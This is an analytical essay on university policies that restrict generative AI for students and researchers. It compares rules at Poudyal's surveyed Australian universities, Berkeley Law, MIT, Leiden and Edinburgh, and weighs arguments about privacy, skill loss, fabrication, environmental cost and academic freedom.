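University policies also often leave it unclear how a rule applies to what a student wants to do. Poudyal compared 15 cases against the written rules of 20 Australian universities, for a total of 300 combinations. The rules clearly prohibited the conduct in 120 combinations, possibly prohibited it in 97, and permitted it with conditions in 27. The other 56 had no defensible answer. None counted as clearly permitted, but Poudyal used that label only for unconditional permission, which universities rarely give.

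The table shows how the 20 universities divided on six of the 15 cases.

| What the student did | Permitted with conditions | Possible breach | Clearly prohibited | No defensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found sources with AI, then checked them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Had AI write an outline and declared it | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Kept one AI-drafted paragraph and declared it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Had AI write most of a first draft and declared it | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
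| Submitted references that AI had invented | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Had AI write an outline although the assignment banned AI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The rules are clearest about AI text that ends up in the essay, because older rules on authorship and ghostwriting already cover it. An AI outline can contribute more to a philosophy essay than a paragraph does, even though none of its text appears in the essay.

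Poudyal measured disagreement between universities with normalised Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*) / ln 5, where *pᵢ* is the share of universities in each of the five categories. It is 0 if every university gives the same answer and 1 if they spread evenly across all five. The declared AI paragraph scored 0.80, among the highest of any case, and the explicit ban scored 0. The source search scored 0.38 because most of the universities had no answer. A low score can therefore mean that universities share a clear rule or that most of them lack one.

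The universities' binding rules did not mention generative AI in 100 of the 300 combinations. In 88 of those, unofficial-looking web pages and guides gave the answer, so a student who read only the formal regulations would often have missed the rule that applied to her.

The last row of the table is the best argument for a blunt ban. Eleven universities' rules did not settle whether the declared outline was allowed, but all 20 prohibited it once the assignment banned AI. A lecturer can therefore make the rule clear with one sentence. However, Poudyal's cases specify exactly what the student did, and a real lecturer has to find that out.

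### Berkeley Law tightens its rules

The law school of the University of California, Berkeley, moved in the opposite direction from Chirikov's instructors and adopted a near-total ban on AI, which took effect in summer 2026. According to ABA Journal's *UC Berkeley Law School restricts use of AI by students*, students may not use AI for "conceptualizing, outlining, drafting, revising, translating or editing" any work they submit for credit, or in any exam. They may use it in research for a paper only to identify sources, such as cases and statutes.

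Berkeley Law gives an example of each prohibition, which avoids much of the vagueness that Poudyal found. LawNext's *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026) lists several: asking a chatbot to suggest a thesis is "prohibited conceptualizing", asking it to flag repetitive passages is "prohibited revising", and asking it to correct grammar is "prohibited editing". Berkeley is therefore stricter than Edinburgh, which tolerates some grammar checkers, and far stricter than the Texas instructors, few of whom banned AI for proofreading. But it expressly allows using AI to search for sources, which 16 Australian universities did not address.

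Berkeley Law's dean, Erwin Chemerinsky, explained the school's AI ban by saying "we want to be grading the students' work" (quoted in UCLA Faculty Association, *AI Ban at Berkeley Law*, 2026). The faculty adopted the policy themselves, which matters for whether such a rule infringes academic freedom.

Berkeley also made one kind of breach easier to prove. If a student cites a case that doesn't exist, the school presumes that she used AI in a prohibited way. That could be wrong, because she may have asked a chatbot for sources, as the policy allows, and failed to check them, without letting AI write anything. She probably gets a chance to explain, but it could be hard to prove how a false citation got into her paper.

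In Daily Journal's *Berkeley Law School adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use*, Linna, who teaches at Northwestern University, objected that Berkeley's rule is "going to be unfairly enforced" and said law schools should change how they teach instead. The University of Chicago Law School is less strict. It bans AI in exams and forbids uses that resemble plagiarism, but it lets students correct their grammar with AI, which Berkeley does not.

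More restrictions may follow, because many teachers are unhappy with AI's effect on their courses. *2 in 3 Harvard Professors Say AI Has Negative Impact* (Whitford, 2026) reports a survey by *The Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper, of more than 460 professors in Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Nearly two-thirds said AI had affected their courses somewhat or very negatively, up from 42 per cent a year earlier. Frustrated professors might ban AI, but they could also replace essays with supervised exams, so that they would not need to monitor its use at home.

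### MIT's menu of four policies

MIT had asked a committee of faculty, students and staff to propose a policy on AI use. The committee's final report, MIT (2026), dated 13 August, rejects a uniform rule because it would be too strict for some courses and too lax for others. The committee wants every course to have a clear policy and a reason for it that relates to what students should learn. It offers instructors four options:

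- unrestricted use, best suited to courses that test students mainly in class;
- limited use, where AI may explain, brainstorm, edit or debug but may not produce a substantial part of the solution;
- required use, for assignments that teach students to work with AI;
- strict prohibition.

The committee expects limited AI use to suit many courses, but warns that this option takes the most thought to define, since people disagree about whether an outline counts as "support". It keeps prohibition as an option but is doubtful about it. It argues that policing what students do outside class is "essentially impossible", so a strict ban risks both undetected breaches and false accusations.

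Levy (2026), who chairs the MIT faculty, told colleagues on 25 August in *AI use policy and resources for instructors* that MIT had no institute-wide requirement for course policies that autumn. Levy offered them the menu to use if they wished.

The committee argues for clearer rules partly because students complained that the guidance confuses them, but two surveys in its own appendix point the other way. In an autumn 2025 survey by the student newspaper, 75 per cent of undergraduates thought faculty expectations about AI were clear, and in a larger campus survey the following spring, 72 per cent agreed that MIT had given them adequate guidance. The students who came to the committee's listening sessions may have been more troubled than most. Students may also find the rules clear in each course but be confused by the differences between them when taking five courses at once.

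A count of bans can mislead. At MIT, for example, instructors are already giving exams more weight and asking students to write or code in class, and the committee wants more rooms for AI-free work. A course could drop its ban on AI at home, move most of the marks to a supervised exam, and end up with more of its grade depending on unaided work. A study of syllabi might still classify that course as simply more permissive.

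### What doctoral candidates may do

A doctoral candidate is usually close to being an independent researcher, which is a reason to give her a researcher's freedom, but she is still in training. The MIT committee stresses that university research is an apprenticeship as well as a source of results, and worries that faculty may use AI agents in place of undergraduate assistants. Similarly, an AI that did a candidate's analysis could improve her thesis but leave her less able to do the next analysis herself.

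Leiden University's *Guidelines for the Usage of Generative AI for PhD Candidates* apply only in its Faculty of Social and Behavioural Sciences, which generally accepts AI for checking language and code. Candidates should discuss almost all other uses with their supervisor, including generating text, analysing data, drawing scientific conclusions and coming up with theories. They must consult a data steward or privacy officer before they share data with an AI tool or let a chatbot interact with research participants, since the law forbids some of these uses. They must declare all AI use, for example in the methods section.

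Apart from those legal limits, the faculty forbids nothing outright, not even AI-generated conclusions, which are a subject for discussion. The main safeguard is a general requirement that the final text reflect the candidate's own "intellectual contributions and critical engagement", for which she alone is accountable. The faculty doesn't define how much contribution is enough, and its instruction to "discuss" AI use doesn't require her to get permission. If her supervisor is vague or never replies, the candidate is in much the same position as a student at RMIT whose course has no AI rule.

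Leiden also has university-wide rules, under which staff may share only public documents with an AI tool. If those rules apply to her too, she would commit a data breach by pasting the unpublished text of a chapter into Copilot, even if her supervisor had agreed that she could use it to help redraft the chapter.

MIT's committee recommends less detailed rules. Candidates would have to state in every thesis how they used AI, and could never list it as a co-author. They would remain responsible for checking AI's output, but each research community would set its own standards for acceptable use. The University of Oxford's research policy, which also covers students, similarly relies on people declaring their AI use.

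These rules and Edinburgh's can treat the same thesis very differently. Suppose a candidate has a chatbot draft her literature review, then checks every source and rewrites half the sentences. At Leiden, she should have talked to her supervisor first and must declare the chatbot's use. Under MIT's proposal, she would describe it in her statement. In an Edinburgh philosophy dissertation, it would be a breach even if she declared it, unless the course organiser had replaced the default. Edinburgh's policy mentions dissertations and "courses" but not doctoral theses, so it may apply only up to the master's degree, before a student's writing starts to count as research.

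Disclosure alone suits the part of a thesis that establishes a result, because readers can then check the work with the AI use in mind. It helps examiners less in deciding whether the candidate deserves a doctorate, since an honest statement that AI developed the hypothesis doesn't show whether she could have developed it herself. If the degree includes an oral examination, they can at least ask her to defend the hypothesis without the chatbot.

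## What reasons are given for restricting AI in research, and how strong are they?

Critics of AI in research worry about fabricated results, lost skills, leaked data, dependence on a few companies, energy use, and the unlicensed text that developers train their models on. Several also appear in the Edinburgh philosophers' case for their student ban. Most of these worries justify less than an outright ban, usually a limit on which tools or data researchers may use, or a duty to check the AI's output.

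### The case for refusing AI

Some of the strongest opposition comes from Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, cognitive scientists at Radboud University. *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez et al., 2025), a position paper they wrote with 16 colleagues, compares AI companies to the tobacco and petroleum industries, whose claims universities also once accepted too easily. The paper rejects the claims that AI is inevitable, that all students cheat with it, and that all students need it. An *Open Letter* in June 2025 had already asked Dutch universities to reconsider their financial relationships with AI companies. Downes, a longtime writer on online learning, doubts that anyone in academia is adopting AI uncritically, since he can't think of a technology that academics have criticised more.

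The word "uncritical" seems to leave room for careful use. *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists* (2025), by the same two researchers, Guest and van Rooij, leaves much less room. Its abstract ends, "Ultimately, contemporary AI is research misconduct."

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack answered both papers on his blog, Replication Index. In *Against the “Against”*, he objects that the position paper treats all AI use as uncritical. In *Is Using AI in Science Really “Research Misconduct”?* (2025), he contrasts submitting an unchecked AI-written paper with using AI to speed up coding and then evaluating the result. He argues that one transparent and validated use is enough to refute the claim that all use is misconduct.

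Schimmack is right about the logic. The claim also doesn't fit well with the American definition of misconduct, which requires a significant departure from accepted practice. According to a survey that Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites, 58 per cent of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. It is hard to call AI use in general a departure from accepted practice when most researchers use it, though particular uses can still be one.

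However, Schimmack's post is also a small example of how careful use can go wrong. He wrote it with ChatGPT and says he read and lightly edited the result, but the published postscript still opens with the chatbot's comments on his draft, including "I'd suggest just a few tweaks". The slip doesn't affect his argument, but he made it while publicly arguing for careful use. He also describes ChatGPT repeating other researchers' criticism of a statistical method and then conceding when he challenged it, which he took as a sign that his arguments were solid. Chatbots often give way to a persistent user, so the concession is weak evidence of that.

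### Fabricated and unverifiable results

LLMs produce plausible text, so they can invent references, data or findings that look real. If researchers publish these, others may build on them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists hallucinations and fabricated data among the risks of AI in science. Ad Valvas, VU Amsterdam's independent newspaper, reports that the Rathenau Instituut sees a sharp rise in AI-generated fake articles.

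Checking AI output is an obvious alternative to banning it. The epidemiologist can look up every reference and test her data-cleaning code on records for which she knows the right answer. Checking works less well for omissions, because a chatbot's summary of the literature gives no sign that it left out the most important study. It doesn't work at all against people who mass-produce fake papers, but they already break the rules against fabrication and would ignore a ban on AI too.

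Reproducibility is a separate problem. If a chatbot helps the epidemiologist write a script, other researchers can rerun it without the chatbot. But when she has the chatbot sort 10,000 free-text patient notes into diagnoses, the model has produced her data, and the company may change or withdraw the model before anyone tries to replicate her study. That is a good reason to require a model whose exact version she can archive, as Radboud's guidance for its Arts institutes suggests, and to compare a sample of its answers with those of human coders.

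The best case for an actual ban is against replacing human participants in psychology research with AI, as some researchers propose. van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argue that this confuses a system that imitates people with the people themselves. They also argue that predicting behaviour does not explain it. Sailors could predict the tides from tables long before anyone understood the moon's gravity. Correlations between a model's internal workings and brain data do not show that the model works like a brain, since parts of a digital clock would correlate with parts of an analogue one even though the two work differently.

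A study that collects answers only from a chatbot has no direct evidence about people, and reviewers can reject it for that reason without any AI policy. A chatbot's predictions of people's answers may still be enough for more limited purposes, such as finding confusing questions in a survey before paying participants to answer it.

Van Rooij and Guest also rely on a proof from their earlier work, which they take to show that training AI to human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so quickly that no realistic computer could supply them. Even if the proof holds, it has little bearing on most research use. They accept in a footnote that AI systems may mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", and cleaning a dataset is such a task. They also want psychologists to keep using computation, and recommend models, proofs and simulations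 as aids to building theories.

### Loss of skill

In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest warns that students who learn through automation won't be able to solve problems when something breaks. Van Rooij and Guest have the same worry about scientists. This worry weakens the argument that researchers can check AI's work, because someone who no longer analyses data herself may gradually lose the ability to tell whether a chatbot analysed it well.

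Schimmack replies that psychologists have lost skills before and benefited. He started out with typewriters and index cards, and the computers that replaced them improved his work. He also has students use AI to learn statistics and compare theories, which he says builds skill. His comparison works for clerical skills, but analysing data also helps researchers judge whether a study is sound, which searching a card catalogue did not.

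A researcher can also lose practice in choosing problems. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. The scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring new directions, but when working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and had AI refine or evaluate it. AI use may also harm the field as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that AI tools help individual scientists while narrowing what science as a whole studies. This narrowing could get worse if thousands of researchers take suggestions from the same few chatbots, and checking by individuals would not prevent it.

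None of this evidence measures whether experienced researchers lose skill. The argument is strongest for trainees, and a laboratory could reasonably require doctoral students to do their first analyses without AI. For established researchers, it supports regular practice and perhaps better training, since only 27 per cent of respondents to the survey above thought their training was adequate.

Trotta (2025) argues in *On the indiscriminate adoption of AI* that researchers should restrain their use of AI to protect what he considers the primary aim of academia, advancing knowledge for humans. On this view, a correct result that nobody understands is partly a failure. But people can study an AI-generated result afterwards, so this is a better argument for requiring authors to understand and explain what they publish than for banning AI.

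### Confidential data

Patients give their records to a hospital or research team for a stated purpose. An epidemiologist who pastes those records into an ordinary chatbot account breaks that understanding, whatever the company later does with them. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht (2024) argues that people can hardly give informed consent to sharing their data this way, because they don't know what a company could infer from seemingly trivial details. He was writing about students, but a patient who has never used the chatbot is even less able to give informed consent.

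Confidentiality is probably the strongest reason for restriction, and one of the easiest to satisfy without a ban. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) argued that universities can protect privacy by offering licensed tools that they have vetted. A licence protects data only if the company complies with it, so for the most sensitive hospital records, a model on the hospital's own computers is safer. Confidentiality therefore justifies approved-tool rules and limits on data, but not a ban on using AI to analyse public data such as weather records.

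### Dependence on a few companies

Guest and van Rooij's comparison with tobacco is about research funding. Tobacco companies cited university research they had funded as evidence that their products were healthy, and van Rooij points out that the AI industry now funds a lot of academic research on AI. This is a serious worry, but a ban on chatbots would do little about it, because researchers can take an AI company's grant without using its products. Requiring researchers to disclose their funding, or limiting what they can accept, would address the problem more directly.

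A university that relies on a commercial chatbot also has to accept the company's prices, its changes to the model and its decisions about what the model will answer. Schimmack replies that researchers already depend on Microsoft Word, LaTeX and R, and that open-source AI exists. The software comparison is weak, because LaTeX and R are free and open, so no company can withdraw them, and Word doesn't suggest hypotheses. His point about open models is stronger, because researchers can use them without depending on a particular supplier. Dependence is therefore a reason to favour open models over proprietary ones. A rule that allows only Copilot protects data but makes the university more dependent on one company.

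### De Fine Licht's defence of some bans

In his 2024 paper, de Fine Licht defended bans on student use under two conditions. Faculty, students and administrators must support the ban after a reasonable process, and the university must not be well resourced. His argument runs as follows:

1. Universities have strong moral reasons not to compromise students' learning and well-being unnecessarily.
2. They also have strong moral reasons not to take part in, or directly contribute to, harmful processes or outcomes.
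3. Unrestricted student use of AI does unnecessarily compromise learning and well-being.
4. It also makes the university a contributor to harm.
5. Universities therefore have strong moral reasons not to allow it.

Resources matter mainly because of the third premise. Teachers can't guide students in using a tool they don't understand, and de Fine Licht cites a rule of thumb that it takes ten hours to get even a feel for each tool. Few universities offered training or time off for this. He argued that students at poor universities end up with free versions, little guidance and less privacy. He also thought a clear ban would relieve students who are anxious about what the rules allow.

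Some people objected that students will need AI in their jobs. De Fine Licht answered that universities could wait until the technology had proved itself, since many promising inventions come to little. That answer has become less convincing, at least for research, because nearly half of the scientists surveyed in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) use some form of AI every day. De Fine Licht himself accepted that if AI became part of everything we do, banning it would be as impossible as banning computers.

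His condition about consent remains more convincing. If everyone in a laboratory agrees to work without AI, it is hard to see whom they wrong. But a doctoral student who joins later hasn't agreed to the ban in the same way, especially if her career depends on the supervisor who imposed it.

### Does one university's AI use make a difference?

In a 2025 paper, de Fine Licht criticizes the moral premises he had relied on a year earlier. He distinguishes two kinds of argument. In a difference-making argument, a university acts wrongly because its own action causes harm or makes harm more likely. In a non-difference-making argument, taking part in a harmful practice is wrong even if the university's part changes nothing.

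The environmental argument is usually that a ban would reduce environmental harm. De Fine Licht cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which he equates with the annual use of 2,000 American households. A typical household uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the figure should be nearer 5,000. Even that is a tiny share of the country's 145 million homes, and developers train these models for a world market, so a ban at one university wouldn't prevent a training run. He allows that students' use might matter more for water consumption, but a ban would reduce that use only if students obeyed it.

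Critics can answer with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of many torturers who each add an imperceptible amount of pain to one victim. Together they cause agony, and it seems absurd to excuse them all. De Fine Licht replies that a single university's contribution to climate change is "effectively zero", even if we count the risk of harm as well as harm itself.

This is the least convincing step in his paper. A very small probability of a very large harm can still matter, and he estimates neither the probability nor the harm. It would be better to acknowledge the potential harm and weigh it against the benefits, as universities do with flights to conferences. He also cites a finding that AI emits 130 to 2,900 times less carbon than people doing the same writing or illustration task. This comparison can mislead because a person who delegates an essay to AI still eats and heats her home.

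He answers the non-difference-making arguments in two main ways. First, the wrongs aren't inherent in the technology, since AI companies could pay their workers decently and use cleaner energy, and universities acting together could press for improvements. Second, the same reasoning would apparently require a university that banned AI to avoid complicity to ban computers too, because they contain minerals from exploitative and destructive mining.

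He gave a good answer to that second reply in his earlier paper, where he made the same comparison but warned that the difficulty of acting rightly in one area doesn't make it acceptable to act wrongly in another. A university can't operate without computers, but it operated without chatbots in 2021. The comparison therefore shows that complicity alone can't be decisive, and we still have to ask how much a university would lose by giving up AI.

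The environmental arguments support avoiding pointless use and choosing smaller models when they are good enough. They could justify a ban only if AI's benefits to research were very small.

### Unlicensed training data

Guest and her co-authors also object that AI companies took other people's writing without permission. This is mainly an argument for avoiding AI even when doing so makes no difference, since no author gets anything back if the epidemiologist stops using her chatbot. Schimmack replies that science is a communal project and that researchers write articles to share them. He thinks publishers exploit scholars far more by taking their work for free and selling it back to them.

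His reply applies to scientific articles but not to the novels and journalism in the same training data. Scholars who give their text away also still expect citations. When a chatbot repeats a scholar's idea without its source, the scholar loses credit, and this harm does recur with use. A researcher can reduce it by tracing ideas to their sources before publishing them. People who think it is wrong to benefit from a past wrong have a reason to refuse AI altogether, but they would need a further argument to impose that refusal on colleagues who disagree.

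### From students to researchers

De Fine Licht wrote both papers about students. His arguments change in strength when we apply them to research:

| Argument | Kind | Does it carry over to researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | Difference-making | Yes, and it is stronger for groups that train their own models |
| Privacy | Difference-making | Yes, and it is much stronger, because researchers hold other people's data |
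| Learning | Difference-making | Yes for doctoral candidates, but only weakly for established researchers |
| Setting an example to others | Difference-making | Yes, mainly for famous universities and leading laboratories |
| Complicity in exploitation or unlicensed copying | Non-difference-making | Yes, with about the same strength |

Banning students from using AI also has different effects from banning researchers. A student who goes without it may learn less about a useful tool, or may learn more philosophy. When a researcher goes without it, other people may have to wait longer for her results.

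### What a ban would give up

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. The estimate is self-reported, and many of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI. It also covers specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures, so a ban on chatbots alone would take away less than the full seven hours.

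A broad ban would also give up some results that researchers could hardly get otherwise. Codreanu and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, as a Nobel-calibre breakthrough. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes Aardvark Weather, which replaced the full numerical process of weather prediction, and Google's AI Co-scientist, which handled research from generating hypotheses to designing experiments. Guest's 2025 claim that AI "is not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work" looks too sweeping given these systems. Researchers could still use AlphaFold under a ban on chatbots, but not under a blanket ban on "AI in research".

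Some fields gain less from AI than others. Stanford HAI notes that experimental validation remains slow and expensive, and that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI isn't helping scientists as much in the lab.

Scientists seem more confident that AI will speed up research than that it will improve its quality. In Liao and colleagues' survey, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, though they had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan and so were likely to be enthusiasts. Only 22 per cent of American respondents to the 2025 survey thought AI would improve the quality of their work. A ban would also disadvantage some researchers more than others. Schimmack, whose second language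 is English, uses AI so that reviewers judge his ideas rather than his fluency.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

*The Paradox of Ethical AI-Assisted Research* argues that if researchers check AI's output as carefully as they should, the checking uses up the time they saved. We can put the question as a simple inequality. AI saves time only if

*a* + *c* < *u*,

where *a* is the time it takes to get an answer from the AI, *c* is the time it takes to check the answer properly, and *u* is the time the researcher would need to do the task herself.

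How often this holds depends on the task. To check a summary of forty papers for omissions, the epidemiologist has to read most of them, so *c* is close to *u* and the paradox holds. But some answers are much easier to check than to find. She can test a script in minutes that would have taken her a day to write, and a proof-checking program can verify each step of a formal proof that took mathematicians decades to find. She can also easily check prose that AI has polished, because she already knows what she meant to say.

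There is some evidence that checking is becoming the bottleneck. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI's output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers. The reported saving of seven hours doesn't refute the paradox, because scientists who do too little checking would report larger savings.

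Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after only about a third of requests, and more often when a request required more expertise. Some of the remaining answers may have needed no checking, and the scientists may have checked others outside the chat, so we can't tell how often they accepted answers they should have checked.

Even if the paradox held for every task, it would show only that careful researchers save little time by using AI, not that AI is harmful when they use it. The problem is their less careful colleagues, who can publish more by skipping the checks. Issues in Science and Technology warns that a system that rewards speed and volume makes AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour. Van Rooij similarly complains in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that researchers have to write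 as many papers as possible, "while good science is slow".

This competition may be the best general argument for a strict rule, since a duty to check puts conscientious researchers at a disadvantage if others ignore it. But a ban that others ignore would put them at a greater disadvantage, because they would lose the tool entirely.

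## Does a ban on AI tools violate academic freedom?

The objection from academic freedom is that researchers should decide whether a tool suits their work, and other scholars should judge the results. A scholar can think her colleague's survey method is poor and still have no right to stop him using it. Likewise, a good reason to avoid AI doesn't show that anyone has the right to forbid it.

The argument has five steps:

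1. Academic freedom covers the choice of research methods.
2. AI tools are research methods.
3. A rule that removes a method infringes academic freedom unless it has grounds in scholarly standards, the law or other people's rights.
4. This particular ban on AI has no such grounds.
5. Therefore, this ban infringes academic freedom.

Whether the fourth step holds depends on the rule, so the argument has to be assessed separately for each ban. It might succeed against a state's ban on a model but not against a hospital rule that forbids staff to upload patient records.

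### Who makes the objection

Dotan and colleagues come closest in print to arguing that a ban on AI tools in research violates academic freedom. They drew on a semester of discussions at the University of Pittsburgh in autumn 2023, mainly in a committee of 29 people, most of them faculty. They hold that researchers generally have the right to choose their question and their "methods of inquiry", so faculty should have latitude in deciding whether and how to use generative AI. In an informal survey of 144 faculty members there, 64 per cent didn't use it professionally, so most had no professional use of their own to protect.

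They object to central control in general, so they would oppose a university that required AI as well as one that banned it. But they accept quite a lot of central control, including common rules on academic integrity, on buying AI tools, and on sensitive uses such as hiring and admissions. They also want researchers to disclose their AI use.

Other versions of the academic freedom objection are less developed. Piotrowska (2025), in *Dismissing the academic merits of ChatGPT is intellectually dishonest*, calls AI use a question of "educational freedom", but mostly argues that chatbots can sharpen a scholar's thinking. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) asked software-engineering researchers whether anyone should regulate AI in their field. One wanted "No blunt restrictions", and another objected on enforcement grounds, calling prohibition "just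 impractical". A third wanted to keep AI out of systematic literature reviews, partly because new researchers learn from doing them.

Most people who invoke academic freedom in debates about AI are arguing about teaching, or about universities that push staff to use AI. This is probably because few universities ban AI in research, so researchers have had little to object to. Another likely reason is that a mandate tends to restrict people more than a ban does. Requiring Copilot for a task excludes every other way of doing it, while a ban excludes only Copilot.

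### Is an AI tool a research method?

Academic freedom fairly clearly includes the choice of research methods, although its founding texts don't list them. The freedom to choose a subject would be worth little if an authority could dictate how to study it. A state that let an epidemiologist study hospital infections but forbade her to use statistics would stop her research. However, a right to choose a method isn't a right to have someone pay for it. Her university can decline to buy her a chatbot licence without restricting her choice of methods, but it does restrict that choice if it also forbids her to use her own.

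The second step is true of some uses of AI but not others. An LLM is plainly part of the epidemiologist's method when she has it sort 10,000 patient notes into diagnoses, but not when she has it fix her commas. A reasonable test is whether readers need to know about the AI use to judge the result. By this test, which is close to how the University of Oxford separates "substantive" uses from the rest, most writing aids are not methods.

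A ban on AI writing aids can still affect academic freedom, which also covers publication. A researcher who writes in her second language may publish less, or later, without AI. But she can ask a colleague for help or pay an editor, so the rule burdens her much less than a ban on using AI in her analysis would.

The question is harder for philosophy. If the Edinburgh philosophers are right that practising philosophy means articulating one's thoughts, then the way a philosopher writes is her method, and academic freedom protects her choice of writing tools more than it protects an epidemiologist's. The department's best argument for banning AI in students' essays would therefore make it harder to impose the same ban on staff.

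The academic freedom objection is much stronger when researchers are studying AI itself. A researcher who wants to know whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice has to ask them medical questions, so a ban on using them would make her study impossible. Critics of AI need this freedom as much as anyone, since they can't document a model's biases without using it. Oxford's policy exempts research on generative AI, and any broad ban without such an exemption is hard to defend.

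A ban that defines AI too broadly can do similar damage. The cosmologist who writes as telescoper (2026) is critical of chatbots, but says in *On the Uncritical Adoption of “AI” in Academia* that much data-driven research in cosmology would be impossible without machine learning. A department that banned "AI in research" because it disliked ChatGPT would also ban that research.

### The limits researchers already accept

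The usual reply to the objection is that researchers have never been free to use whatever method they like. Ethics committees stop them from experimenting on people without consent, biosafety rules stop them from growing dangerous pathogens in ordinary laboratories, and data-protection law limits what they can do with medical records. Few scholars think these rules violate academic freedom, so a rule against AI need not violate it either.

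The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks the freedom to choose a method is absolute, but the third step of the argument already allows for such limits, which protect patients, neighbours and research participants, who have rights of their own. An AI rule that protects the same people is equally legitimate, so a ban on pasting identifiable patient notes into a public chatbot doesn't infringe the epidemiologist's academic freedom.

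These precedents give less support to an outright ban on AI. An ethics committee normally asks whom a researcher will interview and what she will ask, then approves the study, often with conditions, rather than banning interviews. Dotan and colleagues use two such models for AI: guidance that helps ethics committees exercise judgement, and universities' extra review of life-sciences research that others could misuse. Both resemble a default ban under which researchers can realistically get permission. Many countries do ban some research outright, such as human reproductive cloning, but the possible harm there is grave and hard to avoid by other means. Nobody has shown that using a chatbot to clean a dataset could cause harm that is similarly grave and hard to avoid.

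"Scholarly standards" is the vaguest of the three grounds, and it could defeat the whole objection. If Guest and van Rooij are right that AI use is research misconduct, a ban only enforces standards that already bind everyone. But scholars disagree about this, and more than half of researchers use AI tools. Scholars normally settle such disagreements by examining the work, as when a reviewer rejects a paper because a chatbot's diagnoses don't match those of human coders. A ban prevents the studies that would show whether the method works, so an authority should need stronger evidence to forbid a method in advance than a reviewer needs to reject one paper.

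### Can scholars ban AI for one another?

A second reply is that academic freedom belongs to scholars collectively, so a faculty that votes to ban AI is exercising it. The best statement of this idea comes from the debate about teaching, where the blog post *The Trouble with Refusal Rights* (2026) cites AAUP guidance that a faculty's shared freedom to choose course materials "supersedes" an individual teacher's preference for a particular textbook.

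The textbook rule makes sense because students in different sections of a course need to learn roughly the same things before they take the next course. Researchers don't need that uniformity. Two epidemiologists in the same department can study the same infection with different methods, and others in their field learn more when they do. If the experimentalists in a psychology department voted to forbid interviews, the department would infringe the academic freedom of colleagues who use them, even if the vote was fair.

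A faculty vote makes a ban more legitimate than an order from an administrator, because the people deciding understand the work and the minority can argue against the ban and try to reverse it. These are good reasons to let faculties set rules for theses, shared data and joint facilities, where one person's choice affects everyone, but they don't give a majority authority over a colleague's own project.

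### One researcher and four rule-makers

Suppose the epidemiologist wants an LLM to sort her patient notes and then help her write the paper. Four authorities might restrict her.

| Rule-maker | Rule | What she could still do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Nobody at a public university may use one named foreign model | Both tasks, with any other model |
| Her university | Staff may use only one licensed chatbot | Both tasks, if the licence covers patient data |
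| Her department | Members may not publish AI-written text | Sort the notes |
| The head of her laboratory | Nobody in the laboratory may use AI | Neither task |

A government that bans a model will probably say that the developer could pass data to a foreign power. That is a good reason to keep patient notes off the developer's servers, but a poor reason to stop a researcher from downloading a published model and running it on a hospital computer with no internet connection. If she only uses the model to sort notes, she loses little, because another model will probably do. But if she studies the banned model itself, she loses the whole project. She also can't easily escape a government's rule by changing jobs, and politicians are among the outsiders whom the AAUP's 1915 committee wanted to keep from judging scholars' methods. The academic freedom objection is therefore strongest against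 a government ban that covers research on the model. A ban that covers only government-owned devices is much easier to justify.

Universities have good reason to limit researchers to approved AI tools. Dotan and colleagues point out that a university can investigate what vendors do with data, and negotiate access for departments that couldn't afford it themselves. This justifies requiring a single tool for patient notes, but not for public data. The rule could even lower the quality of a researcher's work. If the licensed chatbot changes every few months, nobody can repeat her study. She then has an unusually good objection, because the university would be stopping her from meeting a scholarly standard.

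Dependence on one supplier may also threaten academic freedom in the long run. According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch universities call for reduced dependence on Big Tech*, thousands of university staff in the Netherlands signed a letter asking their boards to greatly reduce dependence on Microsoft, Google and Amazon within three years. A university could meet most of these concerns by letting researchers apply to use other tools, as long as it responds to the applications.

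A department's ban on AI-written text hardly affects a researcher's method, because it doesn't cover her analysis. But the department has little claim over an article she publishes in her own name. The journal may accept AI drafting if she discloses it, and then her colleagues would be forbidding something her field permits. They could more reasonably forbid AI text in reports the department issues collectively, since they are all responsible for those.

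A ban set by a laboratory head restricts the researchers who work there more than any other ban, yet academic freedom gives them their weakest objection to it. The head is a scholar choosing methods for research that he directs and whose results he has to defend. If he may decide that the laboratory will use mice and not zebrafish, he may presumably decide that it won't use chatbots.

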